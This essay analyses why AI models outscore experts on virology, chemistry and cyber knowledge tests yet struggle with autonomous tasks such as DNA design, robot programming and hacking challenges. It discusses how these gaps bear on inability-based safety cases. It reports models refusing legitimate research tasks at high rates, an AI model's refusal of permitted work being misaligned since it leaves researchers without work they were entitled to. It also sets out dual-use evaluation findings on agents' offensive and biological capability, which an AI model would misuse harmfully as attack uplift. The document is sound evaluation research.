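# The gap between AI models' expert-knowledge scores and their success at autonomous tasks in cyber security, biology and chemistry

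## The two kinds of test and the two readings of the gap

Developers and outside researchers test AI models for expert-level skill in cyber security, biology and chemistry, largely because skills that help with research and defence in these fields can also help an attacker. Some tests consist of questions, which the model answers in text. Others give the model a computer, a set of tools and a job to finish, and score what it produces. The two kinds of test often give different results. A model may match or beat experts when it answers questions and still fail at the work the questions are about.

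Models can do well on tests about laboratory procedures but much worse when they have to carry out similar work on a computer. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review written for governments, cites a test in which language models found and fixed faults in virology protocols better than 94% of the specialists who took it. *Same Biology, Different Scores* presents DISSECT, a set of nine biology tasks that includes two matched pairs. The two versions in each pair have the same scientific content, but only one requires the model to write and run code. Models that scored near the top of the scale without code sometimes scored near the bottom with it. A difference in subject matter cannot explain the drop, because the science was the same in both versions, but two pairs are few and the paper calls its evidence preliminary.

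### The terms

In a *question-answering test*, the model answers set questions in text and takes no action. One example is WMDP-Biology, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. A *troubleshooting test* is a question-answering test about practical work that has gone wrong. For example, the model might read an account of a failed virology experiment and have to name the cause and a remedy. Such questions are closer to practical work than textbook questions are, but the model still only writes an answer.

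In an *autonomous task* the model uses tools over many steps, and the score depends on the result. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) built one such task around Gibson assembly, a standard method for joining fragments of DNA. The model has to write a program that makes a laboratory robot carry out the procedure. It can use a command line, Python, web search and the robot manufacturer's simulator. An automatic grader then checks whether the code runs and whether the volumes, reagents and incubation are correct. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) works similarly with ten data-analysis tasks, except that a second language model compares the output with the known answer. In cyber security the usual format is the capture-the-flag challenge, where the model has to retrieve a string of characters hidden in a target system.

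An *agent* is a model together with its *scaffold*, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, shows it what the tools return, and limits its number of steps. (Some papers call the scaffold a harness.) Two agents built on the same model can get quite different scores if their scaffolds differ. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, says that agents can now operate specialist biological AI models, which used to need a trained user.

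An *expert baseline* is the score of qualified people on the same test under stated conditions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives 60.5% as the expert baseline on WMDP-Biology. The report did not assess autonomous biological research, for methodological reasons. Questions are much easier to set and mark than autonomous tasks. For their autonomous tasks, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, plus at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and at least two years of Python. Each had up to five hours per task and could not use AI.

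*Elicitation* is testers' effort to get a model's best performance. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes a thorough version, in which testers revise the prompts, the scaffold and any extra training over several rounds, until failures that look accidental disappear and further work brings little improvement. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an old example of how much elicitation can matter. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory errors in one cyber security test, but in a new scaffold it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

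*Uplift* is how much better a person can do a task with a model than without it. If a data analyst with no security training uses a model and finds software weaknesses about as well as someone two years into a security job, the uplift is the difference between that and the analyst's unaided performance. Goemans and colleagues name randomised trials as the way to measure uplift.

### What an autonomous task requires beyond the answer

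A model that knows how Gibson assembly works has only part of what the robot task takes. An agent in such a task also has to manage the following:

- Finding the relevant facts. A written question usually arrives with everything the answer depends on. An agent has to find out which files exist, which wells hold the DNA and what name the robot's software uses for a given type of plate.
- Choosing the next step. Nobody hands the agent the order of work, and an early choice, such as where two DNA fragments should overlap, limits the later ones.
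- Operating the tools. A tool call, the output that sets a tool running, has to be exact. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent tests, describes a rule under which a call counts as correct only if every tool and every parameter matches the reference answer. Under the same rule an unnecessary call is an error.
- Checking the result. The robot task comes with a simulator, but the agent has to run it and read what comes back.
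- Recovering from errors. Programs fail, and the agent must work out from the error message what to change.
- Keeping to the goal through many steps, including those it spends on side problems.

An agent can be good at one of these skills and bad at another. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, the newsletter writer acribbs objects to benchmarks that average such skills into one number, because building a workflow from named tools, picking the tools and recovering from a corrupted file are different skills. The writer also lists judging whether a result means what it seems to mean. This skill is hard to classify as either knowing or doing, because a person needs to know the biology to notice that an output is biologically absurd.

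One partial remedy is to score tool use separately. *Defining AI Agents* describes a Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent +1 for each optimal use of a tool, −1 for each misuse and −0.5 for each time it ignored a better tool, then divides the sum by the number of opportunities to use tools. If an agent has a high index but fails the task, it probably lacks something other than tool skill. Some of the difficulty also comes from outside the agent. An essay by the AI developer Anthropic, *agents in biology*, argues that biological databases and software are designed for human users, and that agents would do better with infrastructure they could navigate reliably.

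### Two readings, and two other explanations

*How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a post by SecureBio, the organisation behind ABC-Bench, presents the benchmark as a test of what models can do rather than what they know. But an agent needs knowledge to do anything, so a failed task does not by itself show whether a lack of knowledge was the cause.

On the *masked competence* reading, the model has the domain knowledge the task needs, but general weaknesses as an agent stop it from showing this. For example, it might know the right reagent volumes but fail the task because it misnames a plate. On the *knowledge shortfall* reading, the model lacks some of the domain knowledge the task needs. It could still score high on questions, because they cover only part of a field and the task may depend on details nobody thought to ask about. The two readings predict different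 results if testers remove the need to carry out the task, or supply the missing facts.

Liu and colleagues report a small demonstration that fits masked competence. They had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real liquid-handling robot, while a human assistant tried to run each program and passed the exact error messages back. Most of the errors were wrong names for plates and wrong commands for the robot's gripper. The model fixed them in a single round each time, and sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the correct DNA. This was a higher success rate than in the simulated task, even though the agents there could use the simulator. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its own work in simulation. If they are right, it already knew the biology but did not reliably check its work. However, the evidence is limited, because there were only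 three runs of one routine procedure and the prompt included the manufacturer's instructions for the DNA kit.

One result from the same benchmark fits a knowledge shortfall somewhat better. Models did worst on a dual-use design task for which no published protocol exists. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.78 on this task, compared with 0.94 and 1.00 on the two tasks that draw on documented methods. It had much the same software tools available for all three, so difficulty using tools probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to weakness in applying knowledge creatively to a new problem, which is partly a matter of reasoning and so only loosely a knowledge shortfall.

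The gap may also be an artefact of comparing scores from different scales. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.51 on the robot task, above the experts' average of 0.20, but a score of 51% on WMDP-Biology would have put it below the experts. The expert baseline also depends on the test conditions. Liu and colleagues concede that framing their tasks as coding problems may have held the biologists back, since an expert would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated web tool or by hand. Every agent they tested beat the median expert on the tasks it agreed to attempt. This is a counterexample to any general claim that models fail at autonomous work, but it is weaker evidence that the agents are better biologists than the experts.

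A model may also score low on autonomous tasks because it refused to do them. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute (2026) and 15 co-authors gave 61 legitimate research tasks to 16 combinations of model and scaffold, which refused between 7% and 74% of the time. The trigger was most often a filter that the model's provider applies before the agent begins to reason, so those refusals don't measure ability. *Same Biology, Different Scores* reports that some refusals appeared when the model had a tool interface and disappeared when the testers took the tools away. Such a refusal lowers the autonomous score but not the question score, so in a table of results it looks the same as a model knowing the subject but being unable to do the task.

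The way testers count refusals can greatly change a model's score. Liu and colleagues left refused samples out of their averages, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect score for designing DNA fragments, even though it refused at least half of the samples. If they had counted each refusal as a failure, its score would have been 0.5 at most.

### Why the choice matters for an inability argument

An *inability argument* holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. Goemans and colleagues put this strictly, as the claim that the system is not capable of X "even absent any safeguards". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists inability alongside three alternatives, that control measures prevent the harm, that the system reliably chooses not to cause it, and that other AI systems have vouched for the system. Once a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold,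 the developer can no longer argue inability and has to rely on something else.

*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how a developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a particular harm. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, works out how someone could use the system to cause the harm. It then designs concrete, testable proxy tasks that anyone able to carry out the attack should also be able to do. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after extra training on worked examples. The developer must also support the claims that this training would have brought out the capability if it were there, that the system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding strategies.

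Failed autonomous tasks are the natural evidence here, but their value depends on which reading is right. If the model's competence is masked, a person or better software could bring it out. A programmer who knows no biology could write a scaffold that forces the agent to run the simulator before it submits, and a patient novice could paste error messages back, as the human assistant did in the robot experiment. If the model lacks the knowledge, the person or software would have to supply it, which neither the programmer nor the novice could do.

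A knowledge shortfall is still not a permanent barrier. If the missing facts have been published, an agent with web search may find them. *Safety Cases* describes a hypothetical system that cannot develop a biological weapon at release but infers the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. The protection a shortfall gives depends on how hard the missing knowledge is to get and who already has it.

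Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can prove a model is capable of at least a given task but can't set an upper limit on its abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. *Safety Cases* addresses this problem by requiring a margin of safety. Testers give the system easier versions of the task, and if it fails those too, an improved scaffold is less likely to make it dangerous. This is reasonable for a model that is weak all round, but it seems to me a poor fit for one that already answers the experts' questions. Such a model already has expert knowledge, one of the main things it needs to do the task, so the margin consists mostly of agent skills.

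Refusals need separate treatment in these arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) illustrates one argument type with the claim that a system "is not capable of causing serious harm", and supports the claim with training that makes the system refuse. By the standard of Goemans and colleagues, this training is a safeguard, and an inability argument has to hold without it, because anyone who got past the refusal could still use the capability.

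A single task can involve both masked competence and a knowledge shortfall. The human experts in ABC-Bench made errors in biological reasoning, such as ruling out suitable overlap regions too early, and in programming logic. Agents can make both kinds of error too. If an agent makes one of each on an all-or-nothing task, it scores zero, and correcting only one of them would not change the score. *Same Biology, Different Scores* found that the ranking of models can flip depending on whether a task requires code, and that code tools can hurt performance on reasoning-heavy tasks. The mix of masked competence and missing knowledge therefore probably varies by model and task, so it makes sense to estimate how much of a given failure each reading explains.

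## Question and troubleshooting tests set against human experts

The argument that weak agent skills hide a model's competence requires separate evidence of that competence. Most of this evidence comes from written tests on which models have outscored specialists. Its strength depends on who the specialists were and on whether a model could score well without the knowledge that practical work requires.

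### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which a model beat 94% of specialists. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisation recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six years) and asked them for problems from their own laboratory work. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited these in a double-blind process, and SecureBio removed any question that non-experts could answer with a web search. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. They cover virology methods that someone could also misuse, but exclude general molecular biology and a small amount of material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

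A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Four to ten statements follow, and an answer gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Scores in this format look low because one mistake loses the whole question. If every question had six statements and a person judged each independently, someone who was right about 78% of the statements would get full credit on roughly 23% of the questions (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23), while someone who was right about 87% would get 43%. So one person's score can be nearly double another's even when their accuracy on single statements differs much less.

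SecureBio set the expert baseline by giving virologists questions from the areas in which they considered themselves most competent. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that they also had access to the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, almost twice as high.

The 94% comes from a different comparison, in which SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered. The two comparisons do not always give the same ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives 30.8% as the score at the 78th percentile of the 36 experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than that on the whole test, at 33.6%, but SecureBio placed it only at the 75th percentile on matched questions. The first model to beat the median virologist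 was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, about a year before SecureBio could report the result.

Specialists with internet access did badly on questions in their own fields. Each answer records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that a single expert is worse than expected at identifying this consensus. Models are good at it, probably because their training text contains so much of what experts collectively think. The virologist who wrote the post recalls that doctoral students whose experiments failed would ask several colleagues for advice. The expert baseline therefore measures virologists working alone, who are easier to beat than a laboratory team. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, so some responses marked wrong, from both models and experts, may reflect mistakes in the answer key.

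### Scores in 2026

Models have since improved on VCT, but more slowly than the early results might suggest. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the model, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 57.8% in SecureBio's tests and 55.78% in OpenAI's own. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, whereas OpenAI gives them no credit in its main figure. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes across its benchmarks and no distinct step up in biology for the model, which was released on 17 November.

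OpenAI uses the VCT questions as one of four tests of whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. All four consist of questions about laboratory work. OpenAI reports the following results for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human comparison | GPT-6 Astra | If refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (322 questions) | Select all the true statements | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.78% | 63.11% |
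| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108) | Write how to fix an error in a published protocol | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60) | Choose among four answers | 80%, from the experts' most common answer to each question | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156) | Write what went wrong in an unpublished protocol and how to fix it | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.44% | 63.46% |

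Three of the human scores are for a strong individual. The 80% on the tacit-knowledge test is for a group, because it uses the most common expert answer to each question. The group score is harder to reach, and whether Astra reached it depends on how refusals are counted.

On 30 October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version for approved biology organisations that has the same weights as Astra but refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it refused 9.4% of the questions on this test, compared with Astra's 29.2%, and scored 78.3%, or 47 questions out of 60, one fewer than the experts' 48. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score was 85.0%. Astra's adjusted 90% was therefore probably too high, since the same weights scored lower when they refused fewer questions. On this small test the model is about level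 with a group of experts, which is a more modest result than outscoring every virologist individually.

OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may have reached the tests' ceiling, but its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still includes both.

The exception is ProtocolQA, in which test-takers read a common published protocol with an egregious error inserted, along with a description of the failed result, and must give the fix. Astra scored below the 80th-percentile expert even when every refusal was counted as correct, so refusals do not explain the result. A lack of published material does not explain it either, because Astra did better against experts on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures. One possible explanation is that experienced scientists find egregious errors easy to spot and subtle ones hard,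 which would raise the human standard on ProtocolQA and lower it on TroubleshootingBench.

### Wider comparisons in biology and chemistry

Models have also overtaken experts on some other biology tests. Across 27 models from the major developers, spanning about three years, the best score on VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold. The best scores more than doubled on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on two parts of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions for AI research assistants. Those parts are CloningScenarios, which covers multi-step work with DNA, and the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. By 2025 the top models, without tools, beat the reported expert baselines on the text-only VCT questions, GPQA biology and CloningScenarios. They did not beat the baseline on ProtocolQA, so the weakness there predates OpenAI's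 open-ended version.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's main biology and chemistry test sets use open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. Each set has more than 280 questions, which the institute wrote privately, on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. People with a doctorate or equivalent professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model first outscored the biology experts in early 2024.

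The report's headline claim that models exceed the expert baseline by "up to 60%" is relative, not a lead in percentage points. The same scale puts the models of 2022 at −0.4 in biology, which can't mean 40 percentage points below the experts' 38% because that score would be negative. The best biology score was about 61% (38% × 1.6), or about 23 points above the experts. On the troubleshooting questions, the experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. The institute's claim that the best systems are almost 90% better than experts is also relative. In biology, it means a score of a little under 84%, nearly 40 points above the experts.

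The institute says that models now outperform PhD-level experts in both biology and chemistry, but that chemistry is still catching up with biology on the open-ended questions. This may be partly because experts score higher on the chemistry questions (48%, compared with 38% in biology), so the same model score gives a smaller relative lead.

The institute also wrote questions with photographs, such as a petri dish whose colonies the user has to identify, to imitate how a novice would ask for help during an experiment. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks. Models did not beat them until mid-2025, about a year after beating experts at text-based troubleshooting. This delay is some evidence that reading results from images was a separate weakness, and that a 2024 model could know how to remedy contamination but fail to recognise it in a photograph.

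The institute uses a set of language models to mark open-ended answers to its troubleshooting questions, and says that validating these judges is still a significant focus of its work. If the judges give extra credit to long, well-organised answers, they will favour models over experts. VCT avoids this problem because its all-or-nothing format is marked mechanically.

### Knowledge tests in cyber security

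The human comparison is much weaker in cyber security. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) surveys the existing question-answering tests and adds its own. SecEval and CyberMetric contain questions that language models generated from textbooks and other technical documents. CyberMetric80, the version used in *CyberCertBench*, has sources that include standards and research papers, and human experts approved its content. Frontier models come close to a perfect score on it, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. CTIBench covers threat intelligence, the gathering and interpretation of information about attackers.

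CyberCertBench instead uses questions for professional certificates, which Keppler and colleagues collected from public exam-preparation websites and checked by hand. They set the "human expert baseline" at 80%, a typical pass mark for such exams, without testing any people. A model that scores above 80% has therefore reached only the typical minimum for certification, which is a much weaker result than outscoring specialists who can use the internet to answer questions in their own fields.

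Accuracy falls as the questions become more specialised:

- On 200 questions about Cisco networking, which are mostly general principles, the top models met or exceeded the pass mark.
- On 43 questions about the concepts of industrial control security, many of the top models passed.
- On 53 questions about ISA/IEC 62443, a formal security standard for industrial systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed. Its 81% corresponds to 43 correct answers, and 42 would have been a fail. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse.
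- On 141 questions about configuring and managing products from the security company Fortinet, the best score was 62.4%.

Keppler and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty. The easy questions asked for things like acronyms and default port numbers, while the hard ones depended on the exact meaning of a vendor's commands or on operational details. Even the largest models scored below 40% on the hardest questions about the standard and about Fortinet's products, and for the standard, accuracy on these questions barely rose with model size. Keppler and colleagues suspect that the training text contains a lot of general security material and relatively little proprietary documentation.

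This is direct evidence for a knowledge shortfall, because the model had no tools to misuse and only had to pick an answer. An agent would also need this sort of knowledge in a real company network, where the equipment comes from particular vendors. However, the samples are small, the websites over-represent questions that users found difficult or surprising, and the models tested, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier. An agent that can read the vendor's manual might also make up the shortfall during the task.

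### What a high score establishes

A common objection to question-answering tests is that choosing an answer is easier than producing one, because the options supply the vocabulary and rule out most wrong answers. This is a fair objection to the cyber security tests, which always list options, but a weaker one to VCT. Epoch AI compared different versions of the VCT questions and found that models did worse when they had to select all the true statements than when they wrote free answers. Models also beat experts on tests without options. On World Class Bio, a SecureBio test of 96 free-response questions about specialised knowledge that only a handful of people have, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

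A small change in conditions can also affect comparisons on that test. According to Infobae, OpenAI first published SecureBio's result for GPT-6 Astra as 61.6%, then corrected it to 59.2% because Astra had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not. Many differences between successive models are no larger than this 2.4-point correction.

Models may also have seen test items during training. CyberCertBench is the most exposed, because its questions and answers were on public websites. Exposure evidently does not guarantee a good score, since models did not score well on the Fortinet questions, which came from similar websites. In biology, the best protection is to keep the test private. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out protocols they had used themselves, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and then introduced realistic mistakes.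 OpenAI says that these procedures are not available online. The UK AI Security Institute's questions are also private. Models beat the experts on both tests, so memorised answers cannot fully explain their lead.

A harder objection to answer is that the writer of each question has already located the problem. The writer decided that the experiment had failed, picked out the observations that mattered and left out the many that were normal. In a laboratory this can be most of the work. SecureBio concedes that asking such a detailed question takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a person to the point where they get stuck. This reply is reasonable when a person works with a model and can ask it follow-up questions. It does not apply to an agent working alone, which has to notice without prompting that something is wrong. VCT and TroubleshootingBench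 do not measure this ability, because every question begins after someone has noticed the problem.

Then there is the worry that written tests favour published knowledge. Defenders of VCT reply that good troubleshooting questions target practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, and the way SecureBio built the test gives them a good deal of support. The questions came from experts' own experience, non-experts could not answer them by searching, and even specialists with internet access mostly got them wrong. Epoch AI considers VCT substantially more informative than LAB-Bench, which draws on published information, or WMDP, whose questions often resemble a science quiz. Almost all of the VCT participants whom SecureBio asked expected that a model able to match them on such problems would make them much more productive, which suggests that the questions are about things that really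 hold up their work. (None of them was using one at the time.)

However, the search filter shows only that a non-expert could not find the answer, which may still exist in pieces. SecureBio's explanation is that models combine fragments from papers, online forums and patents, including knowledge that people used to regard as tacit. The source of the knowledge matters little for the masked competence reading, as long as the model can apply it to a new case, but it does affect how far the result generalises. A method that many virologists use is mentioned in many places, but the settings of one company's firewall may not be. This could explain why the same generation of models did so well on VCT and so badly on the Fortinet questions.

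Written tests also leave out knowledge that experts cannot put into words. Epoch AI says that multiple-choice tests generally fail to measure "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by doing experiments. It adds that sceptics may overstate the importance of this skill, since virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. Missing physical skill may limit what a novice can do with a model's advice, but it cannot explain many of the failures discussed here, which occur on tasks done entirely on a computer, such as designing DNA fragments or writing code for a laboratory robot.

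The biology results are therefore good evidence that recent models have the practical knowledge that virologists can put into words, but they do not show that a model has enough of it to act alone. The UK AI Security Institute says that knowledge is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give. Comparisons with experts can obscure this, because a model can make fewer mistakes than the experts and still make too many to work alone. GPT-6 Astra's 57.8% on VCT was the highest score SecureBio had seen, but the model still got at least one statement wrong in about two out of every five questions it answered. A virologist who received such an answer could check it against the next result or ask a colleague, while an agent without that check might carry the mistake into every later step.

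## Autonomous tasks in cyber security, biology and chemistry

Such mistakes lower an agent's success rate much more on some tasks than on others. In cyber security, models that correctly answered almost nine in ten knowledge questions solved fewer than a third of the harder hacking challenges. In biology, the same agent could outperform qualified biologists on one task and fail at another.

### Hacking challenges

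Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) gave models both knowledge questions and practical tasks in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. The questions came from SecEval, CyberMetric and CTIBench. The practical tasks included 23 basic capture-the-flag challenges (the Base set), 35 more advanced ones from the existing Cybench collection, and cyber ranges, which imitate an organisation's network. The team works for Alias Robotics, which also developed two of the models, alias0 and alias1, and the scaffold that ran them. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

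| Model | CyberMetric (questions) | SecEval (questions) | Base | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89 | 72 | 67 | 31 | 50 |
| alias0 | 88 | 78 | 67 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 70 | 58 | 28 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88 | 71 | 45 | 10 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | not reported | 75 | 46 | 50 |

The four models with both kinds of score are within two points of one another on CyberMetric, but the best of them solved three times as many Cybench challenges as the worst. CyberMetric therefore doesn't measure what makes some of these models better at practical challenges. SecEval doesn't either, since alias0 scored higher than alias1 on it but solved less than half as many Cybench challenges. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues attribute alias1's higher Cybench score to better reasoning and planning, and conclude that knowledge of cyber security does not imply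 an ability to attack or defend.

The reported expert-knowledge scores are correct, but they don't show that the models knew how to solve the challenges they failed. A model can pick the correct definition of a software weakness without knowing how to recognise that weakness in an unfamiliar program. None of the question sets asked about the challenges themselves, so comparing scores with task success supports two explanations about equally well: the models had the ability but something kept them from showing it, or they lacked the necessary knowledge.

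The paper summarises the gap as about 70% on knowledge tests, 20–40% in attack-and-defence contests and 22% on robots. In the contests, two teams received identical machines with security flaws, and each had to break into the other's machine while repairing its own and keeping it running. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent, and each match lasted 20 minutes. Against GPT-5, alias1 won on two of the ten machines, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two. The 20–40% is therefore the share of machines that one side won. Two highly skilled teams could tie on every machine, which would give both a win rate of zero.

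The match records are better evidence of weakness. Agents rarely broke in, and the services they were supposed to keep running often failed or malfunctioned.

The 22% success rate comes from alias1, the only model the team tested on the robotics challenges. It solved six of 27, mostly the more straightforward ones. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues suggest that models learn mainly from material on conventional computer security and get little training on the software and protocols that robots use. This explanation blames a lack of knowledge, which is odd in a paper that contrasts knowledge with ability. It is plausible, given how badly models did on the Fortinet questions in CyberCertBench, but it remains a guess because nobody asked alias1 any questions about robots.

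The team also argues that the scaffold matters a lot, because alias1 in its own scaffold scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent on two easy machines. However, each rival had a different model as well as a different scaffold, so the lead could come from either or both. The alias1 total also uses its best scores from four matches, while each rival played only one. The lead was smaller when measured by average share of points, where alias1 got 69.6% and the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) each got 42.6%.

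A capture-the-flag score usually does not measure how far a failed agent got. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by splitting challenges into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining administrator rights. Its benchmark, DeepRed, has ten challenges, each on its own virtual machine. Ten models made three attempts at each challenge, with a limit of 60 steps per attempt. All of them used the same scaffold, which let the model write short Python programs, type commands on a machine with standard security tools, and search a filtered version of the web.

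The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. No other model reached more than 22%, and the weakest reached 5%. Because they count checkpoints, these percentages overstate how close the agents came to solving whole challenges, and in preliminary tests no agent completed any of the ten. A language model marked the attempts from summaries of the logs, and it agreed with human markers almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.72 compared with 0.78, on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 1).

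Al-Kaswan and colleagues manually read many of the logs and concluded that agents often failed for reasons other than a lack of domain knowledge. Most models could use the security tools and collect basic information about the target. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then got lost. Some repeated the same failing command or started over, while others gave up. Some got into the machine as an ordinary user and then looked for the flag without first trying to become an administrator. Agents also kept redoing work because they rarely saved what they had found, even though their files stayed on the machine between steps.

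This is the most direct evidence for masked competence in these two cyber security studies, because poor memory and a lack of persistence would hurt an agent in any field. But we can't always tell from a log why an agent got stuck. An agent that keeps repeating a failing command may be bad at changing its plan, or it may not know anything else to try. The differences between challenges are also ambiguous. Agents did best on challenges that followed a familiar route from a flaw in a website to full control of the machine (up to 24.6% of checkpoints), and worst on one that began with an unusual search for hidden material (10.1%). An unusual challenge requires more adaptation, but probably also knowledge that is less common in training data.

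The DeepRed scores also don't show the best that AI agents can do. To keep costs down, the team excluded any model priced above $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, which ruled out some of the strongest models. A scaffold that stored findings automatically might also have raised the scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 of its 60 steps on average, so the limit must have ended many of its attempts. More steps would probably not have helped much, though, if the model was already lost by step 20. Some newer models have completed whole attacks on simulated networks at the UK AI Security Institute.

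Agents often failed the practical tasks, but neither study tested people on them, so the low scores don't show how far the agents were behind a professional. The best hint comes from Al-Kaswan and colleagues, who describe their ten challenges as entry-level, so an experienced security tester would probably solve most of them.

### DNA design and laboratory robots

Biology has better human comparisons, and humans do not outperform the models in all of them. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each of three tasks, and their experts spent a total of 175 hours on the same tasks. The tasks were designing DNA fragments, programming the laboratory robot, and the dual-use design task with no published protocol. All three allow partial credit, and a perfect score is 1.

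| | DNA fragments | Robot program | Task with no published protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (at least half refused) | 0.93 | over 90% refused |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (at least half refused) | 1.00 | all refused |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (at least half refused) | 0.90 | all refused |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 | all refused |
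| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The claim that every model beat the median expert on every task is based on only four models for the last column. That column excludes all the OpenAI models and all but one of the Anthropic models because they refused, so it doesn't show how well the strongest agents can do this sort of work.

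The four models that attempted this task did worse on it than on fragment design, and the lack of a published protocol may not be the only reason. Some drop would be expected even with a protocol, because a good answer has to meet much the same requirements as in the fragment task and several more. The experts' average also fell, from 0.33 to 0.22.

In its account of the benchmark, SecureBio says that the experts were most consistently behind in coding and most competitive on the task without a protocol. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.39 on that task, which placed it at only the 54th percentile of the experts. SecureBio suggests that this task may be more relevant to biosecurity because a biologist's performance on it depends less on Python skills.

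Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.51 on the robot task, with a standard error of 0.14. With ten runs, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.44 (0.14 × √10), close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1. The model must have scored near 1 on some runs and near 0 on others. If it could write a correct program in one run, it probably didn't lack the necessary biology in another, so the variation fits masked competence better than a knowledge shortfall.

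ABC-Bench still tests steps separately, and Liu and colleagues say an agent can complete most of them by writing code once it has found the relevant information. SecureBio concludes that AI has made some steps in assembling viral DNA accessible to more people but has not yet automated the whole process.

### Protein-design tools

In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio gave agents a longer piece of work, redesigning a viral protein with two specialist AI models. ProteinMPNN proposes new sequences for a protein of a given shape, and AlphaFold3 predicts the shape that a sequence will fold into. The benchmark has one task on planning the redesign and eight on carrying it out, and 15 models attempted each task ten times. Eleven experts did three of the nine tasks, with one to four hours for each.

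Seven of the 15 models refused everything, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the whole procedure | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
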